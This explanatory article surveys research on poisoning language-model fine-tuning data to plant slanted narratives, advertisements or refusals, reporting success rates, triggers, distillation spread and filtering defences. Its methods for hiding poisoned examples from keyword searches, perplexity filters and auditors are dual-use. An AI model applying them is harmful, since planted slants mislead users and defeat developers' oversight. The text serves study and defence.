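# Slanted narratives planted in language models through poisoned fine-tuning data

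## Fine-tuning, data poisoning and framing

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting altered examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The first such attacks on deep neural networks aimed to cause plain errors. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace them to an experiment that added stickers to stop signs in training images, so that the trained classifier misread any sign with a sticker. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write whole paragraphs, so an attacker can also influence which story a model tells or which side of a subject it emphasizes. This is harder to notice because every sentence can still be fluent and possibly true. Attackers usually poison the data used for fine-tuning, a cheap and very common step in building such models.

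### How fine-tuning works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training. The pre-trained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set, usually pairs of an instruction ("summarise this review") and a desired answer. People used to write the answers by hand. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now often have another language model write them.

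For each pair, the training program takes the instruction and the answer up to some point, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token. A low probability earns a large penalty. The sum of these penalties is the loss. For an instruction x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

loss(x, y) = − log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. After every few pairs, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. This makes the tokens of the supplied answers more probable in those contexts and, because the model uses the same weights for every request, in similar contexts too.

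The formula does not take into account whether an answer is true or balanced, or who wrote it, so a saboteur's pairs enter the sum in the same way as a careful editor's. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, not the instruction's. In *PoisonForge*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks on 12 openly available models, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded substantially less often when the loss also covered the instruction's tokens.

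Fine-tuning datasets can be very small. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 examples, which they describe as a plausible replication of what practitioners do. Because a few hundred answers can reshape a model, a few dozen bad ones are a concern.

### The poisoned set as a mixture

Chaudhari and colleagues write the training data under attack as a mixture of two sources:

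D_train = (1 − p) · D_clean + p · D_poison

Each training example comes from the attacker with probability p, the poisoning rate, and otherwise from the clean source. In one paper's main single-task experiment, 25 of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, so p was 0.0025. The standard setting in PoisonForge adds 10 poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned pairs make up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens, because they are longer than average.

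The average loss splits in the same proportions, and at first sight 99 parts of clean data ought to drown one part of poison. But they pull against it only where the two overlap. Take the training examples that belong to one kind of request, say requests for a poem. The poisoned share among them is

p · q_poison / (p · q_poison + (1 − p) · q_clean)

where q_poison and q_clean are the shares of poem requests in the two sources. If the clean data contains no poem requests, q_clean is zero and the fraction equals 1, however small p is. Every poem the model meets in fine-tuning is then the attacker's.

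Neither experiment included clean examples of the target task. The benchmark's formal definition requires that target and clean tasks never overlap, and Chaudhari and colleagues chose a target task outside the clean tasks on which they trained the poisoned model. Their success rates therefore come from conditions that favour the attacker. A developer with thousands of clean examples of the target task might see a weaker effect.

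The attacker controls the wording of the inserted pairs. In PoisonForge, the attacker cannot change the weights of the base model (the model before this round of fine-tuning), the training algorithm, the order of the data or the instructions that an operator later gives the finished model. Chaudhari and colleagues' attacker inserts examples only once and does not know the model's architecture. The attacker does need some idea of what the target requests look like. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of attack data poisoning and distinguish it from model poisoning, where the attacker runs the training and hands over a compromised model. They note that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who can not only insert text but also knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack in advance.

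A trigger is the word, topic or condition in the input that switches on a poisoned behaviour. Early attacks on language models used meaningless strings such as "cf", which stand out to anyone who reads the data. Later attacks used a sentence structure, a writing style or a subject. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) aims to uncover attacks that are switched on by the task itself, such as a request for a short poem. Some researchers call such attacks trigger-free because the input contains no special string, but under the broader definition above, the task is the trigger. An ordinary user can set off the behaviour with an ordinary request, without the attacker taking any part in the conversation.

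### Framing: one event told twice

The planted behaviour could be an insult, a web link or, more subtly, a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to give media researchers a common definition of this word, which they had been using loosely. By that definition, a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular reading of it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Omissions can matter as much as what is included, because readers who know little about the alternatives have little to compare the text with.

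Take an invented case. A town library closes while builders replace its leaking roof. The plan allows eight weeks and the work takes eleven. It costs £412,000, against a budget of £430,000. During the closure a van lends books in the market square two days a week, and loans fall by a third. The library reopens on a Tuesday with forty more seats than before. One summary might run:

The town library reopened on Tuesday with a sound roof and forty new seats. The work cost £18,000 less than budgeted, and while it was going on, people borrowed books from a van in the market square.

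And another:

> The town library reopened on Tuesday, three weeks late. Loans fell by a third during the eleven-week closure, when borrowers had to make do with a van that came two days a week.

Both accounts are accurate and would pass a fact-check against the council's records. The first presents the problem as a bad roof that the town has dealt with cheaply, while the second presents it as a delay that harmed borrowers. The two also portray the van differently.

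Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Among people told that one programme would save 200, 72% chose it, compared with 22% among those told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. But Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

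Language models frame what they write about even without an attacker. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared model-written and human-written summaries of the same BBC articles. For a report on mislabelled meat in South Africa, the human summary listed the animals whose meat had been sold in shops as burgers and sausages. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". The usual tests of summaries measure accuracy, coherence and coverage, and miss this kind of difference.

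A single summary that leads with the delay does not show that its author is slanted. A slant is a consistent lean, in which the model leads with the delay for library after library, more often than in some stated comparison. This differs from a false claim. If a summary said that the repair had gone over budget, the accounts would settle the matter. A slant also differs from promotion of a named product, because an investigator can search for the name. Chaudhari and colleagues planted advertisements for an invented company, Gibble, and could count them by searching for the word, but when they planted a storyline, they needed a second language model to judge each answer. Open advocacy, such as "The council should never have closed the library", differs from a slant because it states a position that a reader can see and disagree with.

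A text can be both slanted and promotional, like the marketing copy for food supplements in one training set that Graham and colleagues built. Research supports every claim in the set, but the selection favours the product and each answer ends by urging the reader to buy. Their economics sets come closer to pure slant. They had a model answer the same 200 questions in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced way, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation screening for fine-tuning data.

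### Who can put examples into a fine-tuning set

Companies that fine-tune models often buy the examples from data vendors, who often hire contractors or crowdworkers to write them. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this a very realistic way for an attacker to plant poisoned data. Thousands of people may contribute from home with little supervision, nobody can review every answer thoroughly, and a contributor whose answers look a bit off can explain them as creative variation. That excuse works particularly well for framing, since either library summary would pass as competent work.

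Other developers download their data. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues, and whoever creates a dataset decides what goes in it. The PoisonForge attacker relies on developers using such a dataset without checking it.

Users can also supply poisoned data through their feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that this second model rates highly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists both this stage and instruction tuning as open to poisoning because they may draw on many people by design. A malicious rater can poison the data just by choosing between answers, without writing any. If a company trains on ratings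 from its ordinary users, anyone with an account can do this.

These experiments show what would happen if a contractor inserted 25 pairs, but not how often contractors try. A slant can also be unintentional. Graham and colleagues point out that a company could choose a one-sided dataset for honest business reasons and never notice what else it had taught the model.

A model trained on clean data can also give slanted answers. A chatbot's operator usually places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and can use them to request a particular emphasis. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so anyone who controls a page they retrieve controls part of their input, and some people write pages in the hope that models will find them. NIST classifies control over training data and control over documents that a model takes in at runtime as separate capabilities.

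The difference shows when someone tries to remove the slant. An operator can delete a system prompt in a minute, and a search tool can drop a bad page. A slant learned in fine-tuning sits in the weights and can travel with the model into other products built on it. From the answers alone an outsider may be unable to tell which of these is at work. Someone who holds the model can run the same requests with no system prompt and no web access, and whatever lean remains comes from training of some kind, though not necessarily from poison. (A planted web page can also end up in pre-training data. That is poisoning as well, at an earlier stage and among vastly more text.)

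### Attack success rate, leakage and the comparison model

Researchers describe the outcome of an attack mainly with two numbers. Let S(x) be 1 if the model's answer to request x shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then:

attack success rate = average of S(x) over requests of the target task

leakage = average of S(x) over requests of other tasks

PoisonForge uses these definitions but calls leakage "spillover"; Chaudhari and colleagues call the success rate the "adversarial response rate". An attacker who wants to stay hidden wants a success rate near 1 and leakage near 0. With 25 poisoned pairs aimed at summaries of product reviews, Chaudhari and colleagues got a model to advertise Gibble in 69.4% of such summaries and in none of its answers on other tasks. For an attacker who wants the behaviour to appear everywhere, spread to other tasks counts as success.

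Measured leakage depends on which requests are tested. Chaudhari and colleagues first chose the other tasks at random. Concerned that these were too different from product reviews, they then tried similar tasks, such as summarizing film reviews, and the rate stayed at zero. They computed their rates on 500 answers, however, and with zero cases in 500 the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual 95% bound for independent trials. In PoisonForge, leakage averaged 0.47% but reached 6.6% in the worst configuration. General ability hardly changed in either study. PoisonForge's poisoned models scored on average within one percentage point of the originals on three standard tests, so a developer who checked only such scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

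Neither rate means much without a comparison model. For an invented company the comparison is trivial, because a clean model never mentions Gibble. But a clean model sometimes sets a poem in Texas or opens with a delay. Human writers frame things too. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that about 31% of human-written summaries of health and science news carried a frame, as did about 53% of those of political news. If a fine-tuned model leads with the delay in 60% of its answers, that is alarming if the comparison model does so in 10% of its answers, but unremarkable if it does so in 58%.

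The obvious comparison is the base model. Graham and colleagues have a model judge place each answer on a scale between two named poles, average over repeated answers to the same request, and subtract:

shift = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version captures every change fine-tuning made, including harmless ones. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models fine-tuned on ordinary, unpoisoned BBC summaries framed less often than their base versions (the 95% confidence interval for the drop was roughly 8 to 19 percentage points). For the same reason, Sun and colleagues, in their work on auditing, do not treat a change from the base model as sufficient evidence of poisoning.

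A cleaner comparison is with a model fine-tuned in the same way on the same data without the poison. Chaudhari and colleagues trained such models, and Graham and colleagues used the balanced economics set for a similar purpose. Experimenters can make this comparison because they know which examples they altered. Sun and colleagues consider an auditor who can query the suspect model and its base model but has no access to the fine-tuning data or to an unpoisoned version of the model.

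## Early experiments in steering what a model says about a topic

Early poisoning attacks on language models tried to make them mislabel text. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added 50 poisoned examples to about 67,000 clean ones to make it label negative sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. This worked every time when the poisoned examples contained the title, and 49% of the time when they shared no words with it. The model's accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

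Wallace and colleagues also tried the attack on a text-generating model. They fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments, with poisoned examples meant to make it disparage the Apple iPhone, and read 100 of its continuations. Negative sentences began to appear only with 50 or more poisoned examples. With 150 examples that did not name the phone, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. The researchers concluded that the sentiment of generated text is harder to control than a classifier's label.

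### Model spinning

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that slants a model's summaries towards a chosen sentiment when a news article mentions a chosen name, the trigger. The "spun" model summarises other articles normally. The attack exploits the fact that a news article has many acceptable summaries, including flattering ones, whereas a sentence from a review usually has only one right label, so a poisoned classifier has to make a mistake.

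This attacker controls the training itself. To the usual loss, which compares the output with a human-written summary, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a second objective: a separate sentiment classifier rates the output, and the model incurs a penalty if the rating is not the desired one. The total loss has four parts:

loss = α · (summary error without the trigger) + (1 − α) · (sentiment error with the trigger) + (1/c) · [α · (summary error with the trigger) + (1 − α) · (opposite-sentiment error without the trigger)]

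The coefficient α sets the balance between accuracy and spin. The terms in square brackets keep the summaries accurate when the trigger is present and discourage spin when it is absent. These terms have less weight because c was 4 in the main summarising experiments.

A sentiment classifier takes words as input, but during training a language model produces only probabilities for each possible word. Picking one word would break the chain of calculations used to adjust the model's weights, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the classifier a blend of all the words in proportion to their probabilities. Training then shifted the model's whole range of word choices, and the model did not need to insert a stock phrase.

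The experiment used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, to summarize BBC articles. The classifier rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3% of the spun model's summaries with the trigger and 40.3% without it. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

Some of the spin was crude. Summarizing a report about a lion that had escaped from a South African park, the original model wrote that "a three-year-old lion has escaped", and the positively spun model wrote that "a badass lion has escaped". The spun summary had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 score. Summaries of an article about Livingston, a Scottish town with a mining past, were closer to framing. One spun summary described a strong sense of optimism there, and another described people disappointed by a lack of progress in mining. Overlap scores such as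 ROUGE-1 do not show whether the article supported either account, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that the spun outputs were not always correct.

The effect depended heavily on the trigger. The share of positive summaries rose by 29.5 percentage points for "Mozilla" but by only 8.4 for "David Attenborough". Some articles were so grim that no coherent summary of them could be positive.

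Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested whether training data alone could transfer the spin to another model. They added 79,960 summaries written by the spun model to the 204,045 original training pairs. A clean model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger appeared, a rise about half as large as in the direct attack. The poisoned summaries made up 28% of the training set, far more than a contractor could add unnoticed.

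They had also pointed out that poisoning by data was hard in 2021 because someone first had to write all the slanted summaries, which was the work the attack was meant to automate. Two years later this was much less of a problem, because researchers could ask a commercial language model to write slanted answers on almost any subject.

### Returning to poisoned data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, assumed that the attacker had no control over training. They studied models fine-tuned to follow written instructions across many tasks, and tested whether poisoning a few tasks would also affect tasks absent from the training data. They trained versions of T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on data from ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, after putting 100 poisoned examples into five of them.

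They then tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond. The 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, and the error rate was still 55.6% when the labels were correct. Even the phrase "this talentless actor" could become a trigger for positive labels.

These were still errors that anyone could spot by reading the text beside its label. Wan and colleagues also poisoned open-ended tasks such as summarising and translation, but only to break the model. Its answers to inputs containing the trigger shrank to an average of two characters, compared with 28 for the reference answers. The attack needed only data, but it did not yet produce slanted prose.

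Wrong labels also make poisoned examples easier to detect. An example that contradicts what the model has learned tends to have a high loss, at least early in training. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which included half of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the error rate was 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy had fallen by 3%.

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, wanted poisoned answers that were fluent and still addressed the question. Their method, AutoPoison, uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the answers. One set of answers mentioned McDonald's, and another declined ordinary requests with a plausible excuse. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples for OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. One of the resulting models listed McDonald's first when asked for famous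 Swedish companies. A model trained on the refusals replied that it had no access to real-time information when asked which US state is the largest.

Shu and colleagues could count mentions of the brand name by searching for it. The refusals had no fixed wording, so the researchers used another language model to decide whether each answer was a refusal that gave reasons.

The poisoned answers were also harder to spot in the training data. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 3.90 for the clean answers, 4.86 for those that mentioned the brand and 3.68 for the refusals. A filter that looks for surprising examples, like the one Wan and colleagues tried, would probably not have reliably caught the refusals.

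The evidence that the poisoned models kept their general ability is weaker than it looks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% both before and after poisoning. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%, and the model's score had almost no room to fall.

### Virtual prompt injection

AutoPoison changed answers on every subject. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, kept its fluent answers but confined the slant to one topic. They define the poisoned model M by what it should do with a request x:

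M(x) = the answer to x with p added, if x is about the chosen topic

M(x) = the answer to x alone, otherwise

Here p is the "virtual prompt", an instruction that no user types. Suppose p calls for a negative tone about Joe Biden. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health-care plan then gets the kind of answer they might expect if they had also asked for a negative tone. The model learns to do this from training data that doesn't contain p but pairs ordinary questions with answers written as though p had been there.

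The main experiment used Alpaca 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and about 52,000 fine-tuning examples. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones. They trained a separate model for each of three topics: Biden, OpenAI and abortion. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had written Alpaca's clean answers, also wrote the slanted ones. They then asked each poisoned model 200 new questions about its topic, and ChatGPT classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic.

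| Share of negative answers | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B before poisoning | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Alpaca with ordinary answers on the topic added | 0.5% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca poisoned with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| Teacher, openly told to be negative | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

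The second row rules out the possibility that any extra training on a topic makes a model more negative about it. AutoPoison had a smaller effect because it attached its slanted answers to random questions, few of which were about the topic. Surprisingly, the poisoned Alpaca was more negative than a clean Alpaca that was explicitly given the instruction. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited ability to follow such instructions. The poisoned examples let it imitate a more capable teacher model, and its rates of negative answers came close to the teacher's.

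For abortion, the advantage over the open instruction was only 6.5 percentage points, which could be chance with 200 questions. Yan and colleagues call abortion the hardest of the three topics to steer, though this holds only for negative steering. They suggest that the pre-training data already contained a lot of argument about abortion, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Shu and colleagues similarly found that an invented brand was the easiest to plant. With positive steering, positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%, a bigger change than for either of the other topics. Clean Alpaca was already positive about Biden and OpenAI in more than 80% of its answers, so those shares had less room to rise.

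The attacks had little effect on answers about related subjects. After the attack on Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The largest spillover in these tests came from the attack on OpenAI, after which the share for DeepMind, another AI company, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

When GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, its average rating for those about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its rating for general requests barely changed. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and thought people would find the bias hard to identify without looking things up, but they did not test this on readers.

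### Dilution and filtering

Alpaca's clean data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, so there was little clean material to counteract the poison. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of adding more while keeping the poison at 0.5% of the training data. Without the added material, 44.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. The rate fell to 21.5% when they added as many clean examples about him as poisoned ones, and to 13% when they added twice as many. Both figures are close to 44.5% multiplied by the poisoned share of the Biden examples, which was a half in the first case and a third in the second. A developer could use clean examples to protect a few predictable subjects, but Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can cover every controversy in advance.

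The researchers' main defence was to have ChatGPT score every training pair for quality and keep only the pairs above a threshold. They reasoned that an answer written for a hidden instruction would fit the visible question badly. The scoring method came from a project that aimed to train a better Alpaca on less data, and it kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples.

The filter worked well against negative answers about OpenAI and Biden, reducing the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.03% and 0.15% respectively. For negative answers about abortion, the rate fell only to 0.70%, and for positive answers about Biden it rose to 1.14%. About a fifth of the poisoned examples in that last case survived, slightly more than the share of clean examples, so the filter was no better than deleting examples at random. This makes sense if the clean model's answers about Biden are already mostly favourable,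 because another favourable answer then looks normal. Yan and colleagues report that filtering still weakened the attack in these harder cases, but by less.

Another defense left the poisoned model unchanged and added a request for unbiased answers to each question. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca 7B. It worked better on a poisoned GPT-3.5, where it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

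### What remained open

All the attacks on tone relied on a sentiment score, which measures framing poorly. An article that treats abortion as a privacy issue and one that treats it as a medical regulation issue could both count as neutral, even though they would lead a reader to think about different things. Sentiment also depends on the question. Yan and colleagues note that some of their test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, where a negative answer wouldn't fit. They think this is why poisoning more than 1% of the data had no further effect.

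The models were small, and the evidence on whether larger models were more vulnerable was mixed. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to wrong labels, but that the largest was the most resistant to the attack that disrupted open-ended answers. Yan and colleagues fully fine-tuned only models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For models of up to 65 billion, they used LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. In the LoRA experiments, the rate of negative responses rose with model size from 33% to 40.5% for Biden and from 16% to 28% for abortion.

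Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, criticised the earlier evidence from Wan and colleagues because it covered only three sizes of a single model family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data that included hostile answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. Larger models generally learned more of the bias, but the trend was statistically significant only in the last two of five passes through the data, largely because one family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned the bias, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o scoring close to the maximum. Size alone therefore offers little protection against planted hostility. But these answers were openly partisan, so the result does not show whether large models learn a subtle slant as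 readily.

The early attacks on tone also needed a named target, such as the word "Bolshevik" or the topic of Biden. Later attacks did not. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training on 100 to 500 left- or right-leaning answers gave a model a political lean that extended beyond those examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had proposed a check for spun models that inserts candidate names into test articles one at a time to find any that change the output unusually. The check picked out "Twitter" from 40 company names, but it works only if the right name is on the list, so attacks triggered by a task, like that of Chaudhari and colleagues, defeat it.

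## Planting a narrative that contains no fixed words

A sentiment score can show that a model has become more negative about Joe Biden, but not that it has started setting its stories in a particular place. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could plant that kind of behavior. They fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples, 500 from each of 20 tasks in a large public collection. They then trained another model, Qwen2-7B, on Gemma's answers to test whether it would learn the same behavior.

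In one test, the model receives a title and writes a short poem like one a child might write. The poisoned examples set the poems in the United States, whatever the title. Given the title "Who I Am", a clean model wrote about a seven-year-old with a dog called Max, while a poisoned model wrote about a Texan who eats tacos and dances to country music. The poisoned model also chose Hawaii as the setting for a poem about a flower in a shower, and a Californian beach for one about a funny crab.

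In the other test, the model summarizes food reviews, and the poisoned examples add a suggestion for a meat dish. After summarizing a complaint about mushy oats, a poisoned model recommended a steak with thyme, rosemary and sage. When a parent praised an organic snack that a one-year-old loved, the model suggested chicken nuggets to go with it.

| Share of answers with the planted narrative | Clean teacher | Poisoned teacher | Clean student | Poisoned student |
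|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem set in the United States | 0.2% | 76.0% | 0.3% | 89.0% |
| Meat dish added to a food review | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 72.4% |

Gemma is the teacher and Qwen is the student. The clean models almost never showed either behavior, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoned data.

The number of poisoned examples this took is less certain. Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 for attacks on a single task and 50 for attacks meant to spread to other tasks. Each narrative belongs to a single task, so the number was probably 25, but they do not restate it for these tests. They also report no leakage figures for the narratives, since their finding of no leakage comes from the tests with advertisements and web links.

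### Searching for a concept

Searching for "Gibble" finds the advertisements, but none of the three poems above contains the phrase "United States". Searching for state names would have found all three, but it would miss a poem about Coney Island and flag one about a girl called Georgia. The meat dishes are even harder to search for, because steak, stir-fry and nuggets have no word in common, and a summary may mention chicken only because the customer was reviewing it.

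No single poem looks wrong, either, since many poems are set somewhere and Texas is an ordinary setting. Only the rate reveals the habit, and the gap between 89% and 0.3% is so large that someone counting places would probably need only ten poems to notice it. The hard part is knowing to check poems and count the places in them.

Chaudhari and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. It can recognise an American setting without a list of names, but such judges make mistakes, and the paper gives no error rate for this one. The judge flagged only 0.3% of the clean models' poems, which suggests that it rarely reported an American setting where there was none, although those poems were short and left little room for error. There is no similar check on how many biased poems it missed.

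The poisoned model's answers are also longer: in each of the six pairs that the paper prints side by side, its answer is about two to seven times as long as the clean model's. The poisoned model had probably picked up the chatty style of the language model that wrote the poisoned examples, along with the narrative. A developer comparing answer lengths might have noticed a change, but could not have identified the narrative from length alone.

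### Harmless stand-ins

The main limit of these tests is that none of them used propaganda or political narratives. Chaudhari and colleagues write that "organizational constraints" prevented them from doing so, and they chose cases they considered analogous instead. The tests with poems and meat dishes show that a model can learn a concept from a few examples and express it in new words, but not that the same number of examples would produce a political slant.

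A political slant could be harder to plant than a habit of mentioning Texas in children's poems. Training data already contains many arguments on most political subjects, and Yan and colleagues suspected that this was why negative steering worked poorly on abortion. Developers may also have trained their models to give balanced answers on such subjects.

Both stand-ins also add something to the text, while a slanted account often leaves something out, as the favourable summary of the library's reopening left out the three-week delay. Neither test covers omissions. A judge can check whether a summary mentions a steak, but detecting an omission requires information about what a fuller account would have contained.

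### One task or many

The advertisements for Gibble provide the clearest evidence of how far a planted behaviour spreads. For these tests, Chaudhari and colleagues used Gemma2-9B as the teacher and the smaller Gemma2-2B as the student. They aimed one attack at summaries of product reviews and another at as many tasks as possible. For the broad attack, they took the 50 poisoned examples from across the ten tasks the student would later train on.

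| Share of answers advertising Gibble | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on one task: that task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Attack on one task: other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack on many tasks: the student's training tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Attack on many tasks: tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The broad attack produced some answers so conspicuous that a user would notice them within minutes. For example, after finding two numbers in a list that add up to 53, the student recommended a spreadsheet called Gibble Sheets. The attack on a single task needed half as many examples, and a user who never asked for a summary of a product review would not notice it.

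Someone trying to influence public opinion broadly would face the same trade-off. A slant that appears everywhere reaches more people than one confined to a single kind of request, but it also gives auditors many more chances to find it. It might still be less obvious than an advertisement, since an unusual emphasis doesn't interrupt an answer the way a sales pitch does.

### How a student model inherits the bias

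Large models are expensive to run, so developers often train a smaller model to imitate one. This is called distillation. In the simplest version, the developer sends requests to the large model (the teacher), collects its answers and fine-tunes the small model (the student) on them. The teacher writes the answers, but the loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Google and OpenAI both offer this as a service.

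A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use those as well. At each position in an answer, the student then learns from a whole set of candidate tokens:

loss = − Σᵢ Σⱼ T(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · log S(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here i indexes the positions in the answer and j the candidate tokens, and T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each candidate. Suppose the teacher is writing a poem and gives "summer" a probability of 0.6 and "Hawaii" 0.4. If it always picks the more likely word, the text contains only "summer", but with this loss the student also learns that the teacher gave "Hawaii" a probability of 0.4.

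Chaudhari and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position. In the attack on one task, the student's advertising rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than with text alone. In the broad attack, using probabilities raised the rate from 70.4% to 72.2% on the student's training tasks but lowered it from 36.6% to 32.8% on new ones. They conclude that probabilities transfer the bias more effectively, but the results for new tasks don't support this.

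The student's developer never handles the poisoned examples, but the bias is far more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's. The student trained on 500 teacher answers for each of ten tasks. If the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of the 500 review summaries, about 347 summaries contained an advertisement. That is roughly 7% of the student's training set, compared with the 0.25% that the attacker put into the teacher's. A developer who read a few dozen of those summaries would see the same company repeatedly, but would be less likely to notice a pattern in a few dozen poems set in various American states.

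Attacks triggered by a rare string seem to transfer less reliably from a teacher model to its student than biases tied to a task. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors in language models, which depend on such strings, do not reliably transfer when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in the requests used for distillation, so the teacher rarely displays the behaviour, whereas a bias tied to a task appears whenever the developer includes that task.

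In some experiments, models picked up a bias from text that did not visibly contain it. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a deliberately biased teacher model write creative texts and computer code, filtered them, and fine-tuned other models on the harmless-looking text that remained. These student models picked up the targeted social biases and largely kept their general abilities. Reading a few dozen of the teacher's answers would not help a developer detect such a bias.

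### Why the student can be more biased than its teacher

In the advertising test on one task, the rate rose from 69.4% in the teacher to 76.9% in the student. This rise is weak evidence on its own, because the results varied across the three training runs by 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But Chaudhari and colleagues made eight more comparisons of this kind, covering three other pairs of models, web links, both narratives and two kinds of insecure code, and the student was more biased than its teacher in all of them. The increase ranged from 2.4 points, where the teacher was already at 93.2%, to 25.6 points for the meat dishes.

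The researchers didn't test for a cause, so any explanation is conjecture. The broad attack's spread to new tasks, where the rate rose from 5.6% to 33.4%, is the easiest part to explain. The teacher had learned from 50 answers with advertisements and about 10,000 without, and the clean answers covered 20 tasks that never included advertisements. The student's data contained no such tasks. If the teacher advertised at its measured rate, almost 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training answers mentioned Gibble, spread over every task. The simplest pattern in such data is that answers usually end with an advertisement, whatever the request. In the attack on a single task, the student's nine other tasks had no advertisements, which would explain why the advertisements didn't spread to other tasks.

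The rise on the target task is more puzzling. The student was trained on hundreds of biased answers and the teacher on only 25, so the student had a better chance to learn the habit. But about 150 of the student's 500 training summaries had no advertisement, so a faithful copy of the teacher would leave out the advertisement about as often.

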